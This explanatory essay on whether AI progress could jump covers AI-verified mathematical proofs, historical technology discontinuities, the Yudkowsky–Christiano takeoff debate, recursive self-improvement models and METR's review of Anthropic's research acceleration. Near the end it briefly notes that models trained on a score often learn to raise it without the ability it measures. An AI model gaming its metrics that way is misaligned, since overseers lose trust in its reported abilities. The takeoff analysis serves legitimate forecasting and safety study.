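Computer checking also lets mathematicians accept a new result much sooner. Alpöge wrote the Riemann proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The proof was 17 million lines long, far more than anyone could read, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed it within a day. Dozens of people first compiled the code and got the same result. Two programs then confirmed that its final theorem was exactly the standard statement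 of the Riemann hypothesis, and several independent programs checked the logic.

Proofs in ordinary mathematical language take much longer to check. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that mathematicians are still working through a rival draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 900 pages long, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. OpenAI has also announced a result on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide whether they are convinced.

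Only 127 of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, and the code doesn't always match the paper. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result differs from the written one, though Hansen thinks the code solves the problem. Checking a proof is also much easier than understanding it, and mathematicians may need years to understand some of these results.

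The effects on mathematicians' careers and institutions came quickly. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before the release of 6 October. The survey measures expectations, not job losses, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply.

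After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned in a letter that companies' use of open problems as tests for AI could close lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues signed the letter.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) limits each author to five submissions and requires a video of an author explaining the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and authors and reviewers may use AI. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as in previous years.

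Few other fields can check important results in a day. A new drug needs trials on patients, and a business plan may take years to succeed or fail. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics yet struggle to plan a wedding. Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, expects AI research to follow mathematics within a couple of years.

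## How often has technology jumped, and is AI different?

Knowing how often technologies jump helps us judge whether a burst of results like the one in mathematics was a jump. Between 2015 and 2020, Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts searched the history of technology for cases to compare with AI. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) counts ten events that each brought, in a single step, more progress than a century at the earlier rate would have.

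The team gathered candidates from its own knowledge, online searches and members of the public, who were offered rewards. For each candidate, it looked for a measure with a long history of data, such as the height of the tallest structure or the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day. It then compared each new record with the level expected from the earlier trend. The team examined 37 trends, or 38 by a later count in the same article.

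The table shows the ten largest events, with sizes from AI Impacts. Five others brought between ten and a hundred years of progress. Another 48 were also at least ten years ahead of trend, but the earlier records were too sparse or erratic for Grace to find them clearly remarkable.

| Event | Year | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
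| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Greatest altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
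| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per unit weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

### A bomb, a telegraph and a flight

Engineers can rate an explosive by how much TNT would do the same job. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from roughly 0.5 on this scale to 2. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. If earlier progress was exponential, explosives doubled in strength every 500 years, and the size of the jump is roughly:

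log2(4,500 ÷ 2) ≈ 11.1 doublings

11.1 × 500 ≈ 5,600 years

These rounded figures give a slightly smaller jump than AI Impacts' 7,000 years. If progress was linear instead, explosives gained only 0.0015 a year, and the jump is about three million years. The jump is huge either way, unlike the Great Eastern's, which nearly vanishes if one expects hyperbolic growth.

Whether the first transatlantic telegraph counts as a jump also depends on the measure, in this case the length of the message. Until 1858 the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week. The new cable could carry 98 words in 16 hours, or about one word every ten minutes. A message of 140 characters, the length AI Impacts chose, would have taken around four hours, which was a jump of two thousand years. But a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship,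 so the cable was no progress for messages that long. It also failed after about a month, and eight years passed before anyone laid another that worked.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how steady progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, which record-breaking ocean liners did not average until 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. Aircraft got faster over the next 16 years but lacked the range to cross. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in 1919, they flew about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so the record for crossing speed reflected all those years of improvement at once.

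People could have predicted a jump of this kind. An intercontinental missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Grace points out that anyone who saw rockets improving faster than aircraft could have predicted that the speed record would jump as soon as a rocket had the range. Forecasters can look for similar jumps in AI by asking what else a system needs before people can use an ability it already has.

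### Where the jumps came

Jumps were much more common in trends that measured a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the less certain ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. One determined builder can push a single feature far beyond what most customers want. The steamship Great Eastern ran at a loss for years, and the Paris Gun, which could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. By the same reasoning, we should expect more jumps on individual AI benchmarks than in the overall usefulness of AI.

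A jump was also a sign of faster progress to come. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before YBa2Cu3O7 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking.

Famous inventions often produced no clear jump. Deaths from syphilis in the United States fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been widely used. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which removed seeds from cotton, was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its time, but the records are too poor to be sure.

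Neither of the two AI trends jumped by AI Impacts' standard. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so evenly from 1984 to 2018 that a 2008 result only four years ahead of trend stands out on the chart. AlexNet, the neural network whose success in a 2012 image-labelling contest helped start the deep learning boom, was also only a few years ahead of its trend, which was based on just two years of earlier contests.

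A four-year lead would be enormous on today's measures of AI. Claude Mythos Preview drew wide attention when it was four to five months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend. The history of chess and image recognition is therefore good evidence against a jump on the scale of the telegraph, but we can infer little from it about jumps of one or two years, which could matter a great deal now.

### From cases to a base rate

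AI Impacts studied 38 technology trends and found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of them, or about a third. That share is too high for technology in general, because the team mostly studied trends in which someone already suspected a jump. AI Impacts treats it as a loose upper limit. Such jumps happened only about once every thousand years per trend, but they accounted for 14% of all the progress in the trends studied.

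The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by starting from a Wikipedia list of technologies, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. Of 50 technologies, Sempere judged that 19 had seen a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps looked big. Sempere guessed that about a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, or four of the 50 technologies (8%).

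Leaving out printing, the technologies with big jumps took an average of 88 years to reach the first one, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginnings. That is roughly a 1% chance a year for a technology that jumps at some point. For AI, Sempere raised the estimates to a 30% chance of ever seeing a large, robust jump and, if there is one, a 2% chance a year of it happening. Together these imply about a 5% chance of such a jump in any one decade (0.30 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 0.055).

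Sempere admitted that the adjustment for AI had no principled basis. One reason for it was GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, which was ten times the size of the largest model before it. Critics replied that GPT-3 predicted text about as well as earlier trends implied for a model that large, so the surprise was how much OpenAI was willing to spend. The judgements about the other technologies are also rough, because one person made them by reading encyclopedia articles. But AI Impacts had studied eight of the same technologies and confirmed large, robust jumps in three, which is close to the one-third share that Sempere assumed.

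A deeper objection is that with enough hindsight and measures, almost any development can look gradual. European and American shipbuilders improved their ships over centuries, but the result was sudden for Japan when American steamships arrived in 1853. A base rate for jumps in technology is therefore a poor guide to how often people experience sudden consequences, though it is still useful for judging a claim that AI itself is about to leap ahead.

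### Were nuclear weapons sudden?

Nuclear weapons are the favourite example of people who expect AI to jump, but the first bombs were so expensive that they were not clearly an advance in explosive power per dollar. Some critics think this misses the point, because nuclear fuel holds about a million times as much energy per unit of weight as chemical explosives. Physicists could have seen this from measurements of atomic masses, but nobody could have learned it by extending a trend in TNT. On this view, AI forecasters should study the physical limits of computing instead of the history of ships and bridges.

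Others reply that the physics explains why nuclear weapons were powerful, but not why the first ones were immediately usable. Lasers had a comparable physical advantage over earlier light sources, yet the first laser was almost useless. Its inventor could build a weak version and improve it later. The Manhattan Project had to produce a weapon during the war that an aircraft could carry, and by one estimate a single bomb used a billion dollars' worth of uranium. So its engineers solved many practical problems before they tested anything.

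AI has so far developed more like the laser. Companies sell imperfect models, learn from their customers and release better models a few months later. If a company kept its models secret until they were extremely capable, AI's development would be more like the bomb's, at least for everyone outside the company.

Grace lists four features that may explain why nuclear weapons came so abruptly. The weapons used a newly discovered source of energy, and governments probably raised spending on explosives research very sharply to build them. By the time scientists understood that such weapons were possible, it was already worth building them on a huge scale. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material. Two of these features fit AI badly, because researchers have discussed human-level AI since the 1950s, and companies that already invest about $600 billion a year in data centres would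 struggle to multiply their spending suddenly. But AI might depend on an undiscovered principle, or have a threshold similar to critical mass.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that AI has a critical mass. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a 2008 passage in which he suggests that general intelligence may have a threshold, so that a machine becomes "far more powerful once the last gear is added". He also expected progress to speed up abruptly once AI began improving itself.

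Paul Christiano argued the opposing case in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He wrote that it is usually easier to build a worse version of something than the thing itself, and that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as large an effect. He concluded that some company would build AI that changed the world a great deal before any company built AI that changed it completely. Christiano considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception to this pattern. He said he would be fairly convinced of a jump in AI if the arguments for it were nearly as strong as those for a jump in explosives, but he did not think they were.

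The gradual takeoff that Christiano expected would still be very fast. The four-year doubling of world output in his definition requires growth of about 19% a year (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19), around six times the recent rate. He thought it would probably take years, not decades, to get from AI that could produce 50% growth a year to AI that could produce 100%. He expected AI to continue a long acceleration in economic growth without a sudden jump.

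Yudkowsky and Christiano largely agree that progress would be explosive once AI matched people at everything. They disagree about the period before that. Christiano expects weaker AI to have already transformed the economy by then, so governments and safety researchers would be working in a rapidly changing world. Yudkowsky expects much less warning. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that people on both sides rely too heavily on world output, because AI could become dangerous, or very useful for making other AI safe, before it had much effect on economic growth.

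Yudkowsky and Christiano debated these questions online in late 2021. Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's description of a slower takeoff as faster progress, because people who expected a gradual takeoff usually thought AI's large effects were further away. Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff, but according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

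Yudkowsky and Christiano found few near-term events on which their forecasts differed much. One was whether AI would be capable of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 16%, while Christiano put it at about 8%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The result counts slightly in Yudkowsky's favour, though both thought it unlikely. Progress that is faster than expected can also still be smooth.

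### One missing insight

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* lists the main reasons people give for treating AI as an exception. One is that intelligence may rest on a single simple idea. Intelligence seems to have evolved quickly, and some people suspect that many other intellectual tasks require little beyond the thinking needed to play Go. If researchers have yet to find this idea, discovering it could bring a huge advance in one step.

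AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps have still been rare. To argue that AI will jump because intelligence is simple, one would need evidence that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Deep learning may already be that simple idea, in which case much of the remaining work is adding computing power, which companies do gradually.

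Recent experience supports the reply. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given result has fallen by roughly two-thirds each year for about a decade. It attributes this mostly to many small improvements and much less to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

The same report also contains a good candidate for a missing insight. One of its contributors, Alexander Lerchner, proposes that AI trained on human writing may be unable to form new basic concepts. Suppose a company trained a modern model on as much text as is used today, but the text reflected only what people knew before Newton. According to the report, this model would be highly unlikely to work out general relativity, because it would lack ideas such as universal gravitation and calculus. If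 that is right, AI that could form new basic concepts would be something new. But it would still have to test those concepts against the physical world, and experiments take time no matter how fast the AI thinks.

### A threshold of generality

Chimpanzees share about 95% of our DNA, but only humans have built cities and spacecraft. Yudkowsky treats this as a hint that a small change can move a mind past a threshold beyond which it can learn almost anything. If AI is now below that threshold, as chimpanzees are, a modest improvement could have enormous effects.

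Christiano considers the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff, but still a weak one. Evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction, and the ability to do science was a side effect, so there was no selection for chimpanzees that were slightly good at physics. AI companies train their models to be useful at every stage, so an AI with the overall ability of a chimpanzee would be far more useful than a chimpanzee. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language, which lets groups share what they learn.

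*Continuing the takeoffs debate* takes up this last point by dividing the skills behind human intelligence into general ones such as memory, social ones such as reading emotions, and cultural ones such as language, imitation and teaching. Chimpanzees are good at the first two kinds but very weak in the third. Even parrots, which can pronounce words, have no simple language of their own. Otherwise clever animals can therefore lack a whole set of skills, and gaining it can greatly change what they can do. Christiano's reply works only if AI developers keep finding and adding such skills as soon as they become possible.

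Language models have already crossed the threshold that chimpanzees did not, since they learn from human language and culture from the start. The ability they most obviously lack is learning on the job, which Dwarkesh Patel stressed. If developers gave them this ability all at once, the effects could be large, because AI systems can copy what one of them has learned to all the others. But partial solutions already exist, such as notes that an agent keeps for later use, so gradual improvement seems more likely than a sudden jump.

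### Unused computing power

Another argument for a sudden jump is that finding a good design for AI may take much more computing power than training a system with that design. Training, in turn, takes more than running the finished system. By the time researchers find the right design, they would therefore have enough computers to train an AGI and run millions of copies of it within a short time.

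AI Impacts thinks people who make this argument confuse the number of copies with the size of the advance. A company can put a better audio player on millions of computers in a day, but each copy replaces a program that was only slightly worse. In the same way, a new AI model usually takes over computers that were running the previous one, so easy copying can spread a jump quickly but does not create it.

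The argument is strongest if a new method makes far better use of existing chips, and the size of such a jump can be measured against the trend in computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, more spending and better algorithms together multiply the effective computing power behind AI by about ten each year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11, which they round down). At that rate, a method that made all existing chips a hundred times as productive overnight would be a jump of about two years. A jump of ten years, AI Impacts' lowest threshold, would require a ten-billion-fold improvement. Measured against the trend in algorithms alone, a hundredfold gain would be a jump of a little over four years.

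Even a two-year jump would be by far the largest in AI's recent history. But the calculation assumes that a better method does the same things with fewer resources. It can't measure the jump from a method that does something no existing model could do, however many resources it used.

### Competition with people

Gradual improvement might also have a sudden effect if AI becomes much more valuable past a certain point, though AI Impacts gives an economic reason to doubt this. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to about a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first such gun would be far better but also far more expensive, so value for money would not jump.

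AI Impacts' reply works only if developers know where the threshold is and can reach it by spending more. But the usefulness of coding agents in late 2025 surprised many programmers. The reply is more convincing for a goal that everyone can see in advance, such as a driverless car.

Human ability looks like another threshold, since an employer has little reason to replace a worker with a machine that does the job slightly worse. But AI overtakes different people at different tasks in different years, because people differ widely in skill and most jobs combine many tasks. AI can also be far better than people at one part of a job by the time it is adequate at the rest. For example, a self-driving car might be much better than people at noticing cyclists before it was safe enough to drive alone. Cyclists could then suddenly become safer when such cars came into use, even though the cars had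 improved gradually.

### A series of changes

Genewein and colleagues expect the first human-level AI to be uneven in the same way. They define AGI as a system that matches the median person on most intellectual tasks. Current models far exceed people at some of these tasks and fall short at others, so the first system to meet this definition would already be superhuman in many respects.

They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that would reliably do better on a single problem than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on it for ten years with the technology of 2010. They see four ways to get from AGI to ASI, which could all happen at once. Companies could add computing power and data, researchers could discover new methods, large groups of AI systems could work together, or AI could improve itself. It might be hard to tell when a system had reached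 ASI, because ordinary tasks would not reveal the difference and nobody has a general test for abilities beyond those of people.

Genewein and colleagues think, with low confidence, that AI will either level off before AGI or pass fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of ASI. They find it implausible that AI would stop at exactly the human level, since companies could still run millions of copies together. They make an exception for explosive self-improvement, which they can't rule out. They think that if progress keeps accelerating, the future may be better described as "a series of transformative societal changes" than as one great step. Each change would follow from advances that AI made possible in some area of science or technology.

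Falling costs could produce such a series even if the best models stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload will fall to a quarter of its previous level each year as chips and algorithms improve. At that rate, computing work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Anyone could then afford the kind of effort that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026, including people searching for flaws in other people's software.

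## Could AI that does AI research cause a break?

People made every improvement in AI Impacts' collection of technologies, but AI models already write code and help run experiments at the companies that build them. If they came to do most of that research, each generation could help build the next one sooner, a process called recursive self-improvement. This possibility is the main reason to think that AI progress might depart sharply from its past trend, even though most technologies have advanced gradually.

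### A model of the feedback loop

When AI does AI research, better AI can do more of it, but the research becomes harder once the easy ideas are gone. A simple equation shows how these two effects combine.

Suppose a company's computing power stays fixed, and let S be the level of its software, meaning how much it can achieve with the same chips. Then:

growth rate of S = c × L^a × S^(−b)

Here L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The exponent a measures how strongly extra labour speeds up progress, and b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

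While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, L depends on S, because better software gets more research out of the same chips. If L rises in proportion to S, the equation becomes:

growth rate of S = c × S^(a − b)

Growth speeds up if a is larger than b and slows down if b is larger, even with AI doing all the work. The table shows how long each doubling of S takes if the first takes a year.

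| Doubling | a − b = 0.5 | a − b = 0 | a − b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 34 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| All five | 34 months | 60 months | 135 months |

When a − b is 0.5, every doubling raises the growth rate by 41% (2^0.5 ≈ 1.41), so each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. When a − b is −0.5, each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last.

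Even in the accelerating case, which is what people usually mean by an intelligence explosion, the software improves continuously. Monthly measurements would show the pace rising for nearly three years. The formula reaches infinity after about 41 months, but it must stop applying before then because no program can do useful work without computation.

Customers could still see jumps. If a company on the accelerating curve released a model every six months, its software would improve by about 37% before the first release and almost fivefold between the releases in months 30 and 36.

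Holding computing power fixed also leaves out a second loop, in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips. Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate early in 2026. This loop is slower because data centres take about two years to build. OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn suggests the loop can also stall.

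### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had access to data that AI companies normally keep secret. The data included the scores of unreleased models, the computing power Anthropic used for each kind of training, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and records of how efficient its methods had become. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

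The main measure was Anthropic's own capability index, the AECI. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

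Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The drop to 1.4 fits the evidence that Anthropic was partly catching up with OpenAI. A company that is behind can gain by rediscovering what its rivals already know, but it can't keep doing so once it takes the lead.

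Even so, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A year earlier, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) had suggested that a threefold increase in the pace of AI progress might be a sign that AI was having "truly transformative effects" on research, since companies were already investing at a possibly unsustainable rate just to maintain the existing pace. Three times is now at the upper end of what METR considers plausible for Anthropic.

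METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested Claude Mythos Preview's unusually large size as a reason for the jump at its release. Size may still explain that jump, but it can't explain the acceleration over the whole year.

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other causes more important in late 2025. If Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without its help they would have been improving about 1.2 times as fast. Most of the help came from AI assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

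METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed information.

METR may have overestimated the acceleration if it gave too little weight to causes other than AI, or if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. The AECI also favours tasks with easily checked answers. But METR may have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

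Outsiders can do little to settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's report of about 100 pages. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that giving other companies "a roadmap" would make the risks that worry METR worse. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though they do give it access to their models.

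Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x, and it considered a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

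The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

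### From a doubled pace to tenfold faster researchers

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubled pace implies a much larger effect on the researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Her calculation begins with the fact that better models come from both software and computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. If software normally accounts for a share s of progress, the required speed-up is:

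1 + 1 ÷ s

This gives 2.5 if software accounts for two-thirds of progress and 3 if it accounts for half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI caused.

Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour, and experiments need chips. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so a is 0.5 in the model above. The rate of software progress then rises only with the square root of labour, so doubling the rate takes four times as much labour.

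Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic can't hire people much faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about ten times, meaning that researchers work as if they had ten days for every calendar day. That is a bigger gain than giving each researcher's work to a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

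The simple model can reproduce this figure. If software used to triple every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, and now improves 2.5 times as fast, it needs 6.25 times as much labour at first (2.5²). Four months at the new pace would bring about 0.8 more doublings than four months at the old one. If a and b are equal, the labour needed then rises by another factor of 1.7, to about 11 times the original amount. After a full year, it would be more than 30 times the original amount. The result depends heavily on when AI started to drive the acceleration, and METR thinks other causes were important at first.

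Even before this last adjustment, the result depends heavily on the other assumptions. One of them, used in the table, is that software accounts for two-thirds of normal progress.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up in software | Labour if a = 0.7 | Labour if a = 0.5 | Labour if a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 times | 3.7 times | 6.3 times | 21 times |
| 1.7 times (80% of METR's acceleration) | 2.1 times | 2.9 times | 4.3 times | 11 times |
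| 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.0 times | 2.6 times | 4.8 times |

If AI has sped up progress by a factor of only 1.4, Cotra's method implies that researchers are about 2.6 times as productive, which is much easier to believe than ten times. If experiments matter much more than labour, doubling the pace would require such a large productivity gain that the doubling becomes doubtful.

*My picture of the present in AI* works in the opposite direction, from engineers' productivity to overall progress. It estimates that AI made engineers at one company 1.6 times as fast but total progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of research labour, experiments need chips, and software accounts for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. With a software share of 70%, Cotra's formula gives a total speed-up of 1.2 for about 1.65 times as much labour. The two calculations are therefore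 compatible, and the dispute is over how productive researchers have become.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees using its best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra notes that this fits her estimate of ten well, but the polls offer little support for it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered them very weak evidence, partly because employees answered with little thought. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

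Outsiders had also doubted a smaller claim, Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that if this were true, Anthropic would have to value AI as much as having employees who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without it. Redwood Research thought a gain of that size very unlikely.

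The amount of code is a firmer but less direct measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were each producing eight times as many lines a day by the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, the figure implies coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. This evidence is consistent with a gain of between two and eight times, so a tenfold gain by October is possible but far from established.

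### Is the loop strong enough?

A large speed-up today doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. In an essay for Noah Smith's blog, Naam calculates that the feedback would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to keep going without outside help, let alone to run away. He expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with other technologies, and eventually to do research on its own, but he sees no sign of a sudden explosion. In the model, this means a is roughly a tenth to a fifth of b. If b were 1, each doubling of software would take 1.7 to 1.9 times as long as the last.

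Naam also points to how much help AI still needs. Without human help, OpenAI's models completed only 86% of its staff's shortest research tasks, those that take a person less than 15 minutes. At Anthropic, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks, but the company's chart shows none that AI completed autonomously. Fully autonomous research would require AI to link many such tasks over weeks or months.

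These figures are good evidence that AI couldn't run a laboratory by itself in 2026. They are weaker evidence about how strong the feedback is, because an assistant that needs frequent correction can still make a researcher much faster.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise find diminishing returns. But almost everyone in this debate accepts that ideas get harder to find, and in the model b can be well above zero without stopping an explosion, as long as it is not larger than a.

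The history of AI progress doesn't settle this, because staff, computing power and software all grew together. Suppose research staff doubled every year, computing power for experiments quadrupled and software tripled, which is about 1.58 doublings. The last two figures are close to Genewein and colleagues' estimates for AI as a whole, while the figure for staff is invented. For software to have grown steadily, the growth in staff and chips must have exactly made up for ideas getting harder:

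Labour and experiments matter equally: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = b × 1.58, so b ≈ 0.95 and a − b ≈ −0.45

Only labour matters: 1 × 1 = b × 1.58, so b ≈ 0.63 and a − b ≈ 0.37

Given the same history, the loop slows down in the first case and accelerates sharply in the second. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether more or better thinking can replace experiments. AI might choose experiments more wisely, run them on a smaller scale or find mistakes before they waste computing time. If it can't do this well enough, thousands of AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for results.

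The implied gain in researchers' productivity is so large because Cotra assumes that experiments matter as much as labour. But the more experiments matter, the less likely the loop is to sustain itself on a fixed number of chips, so the same assumption also weakens the argument for an explosion.

Companies are still adding chips. Suppose AI does the research, and the amount of AI labour depends on both the software and the number of chips. If the number of chips keeps quadrupling each year, then in the first case above software would settle at about 4.4 doublings a year, 2.8 times the old rate. That would be a lasting trend break without an explosion, though it would end if the supply of chips stopped growing. Cotra calculates that software would have to improve at about this rate to explain METR's doubled pace. One would therefore expect METR's finding either near the start of an explosion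 or from a loop too weak to cause one.

### Mathematics as a precedent

Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow the same path as mathematics, where AI went from making small improvements to solving famous problems in about 18 months. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, he says, but it can't edit his videos. He thinks this won't prevent rapid self-improvement, because AI does best where a program can score the results, and AI research produces many results that can be scored this way.

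Researchers could measure progress by pretraining loss, by how fast a model learns an unfamiliar video game, or by how many open mathematical problems it solves. Patel argues that a discovery made by pursuing one score often helps with others. For example, researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images. He expects AI that excels only at AI research to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and to produce systems as generally capable as people.

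Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replied that choosing what to measure is most of the work. Models trained to maximize a score often learn to raise it without gaining the ability it is meant to measure, so someone has to turn a vague goal such as good judgement into a test that is hard to cheat. Creating these tests and their data may require the human effort that Patel expects AI to replace.

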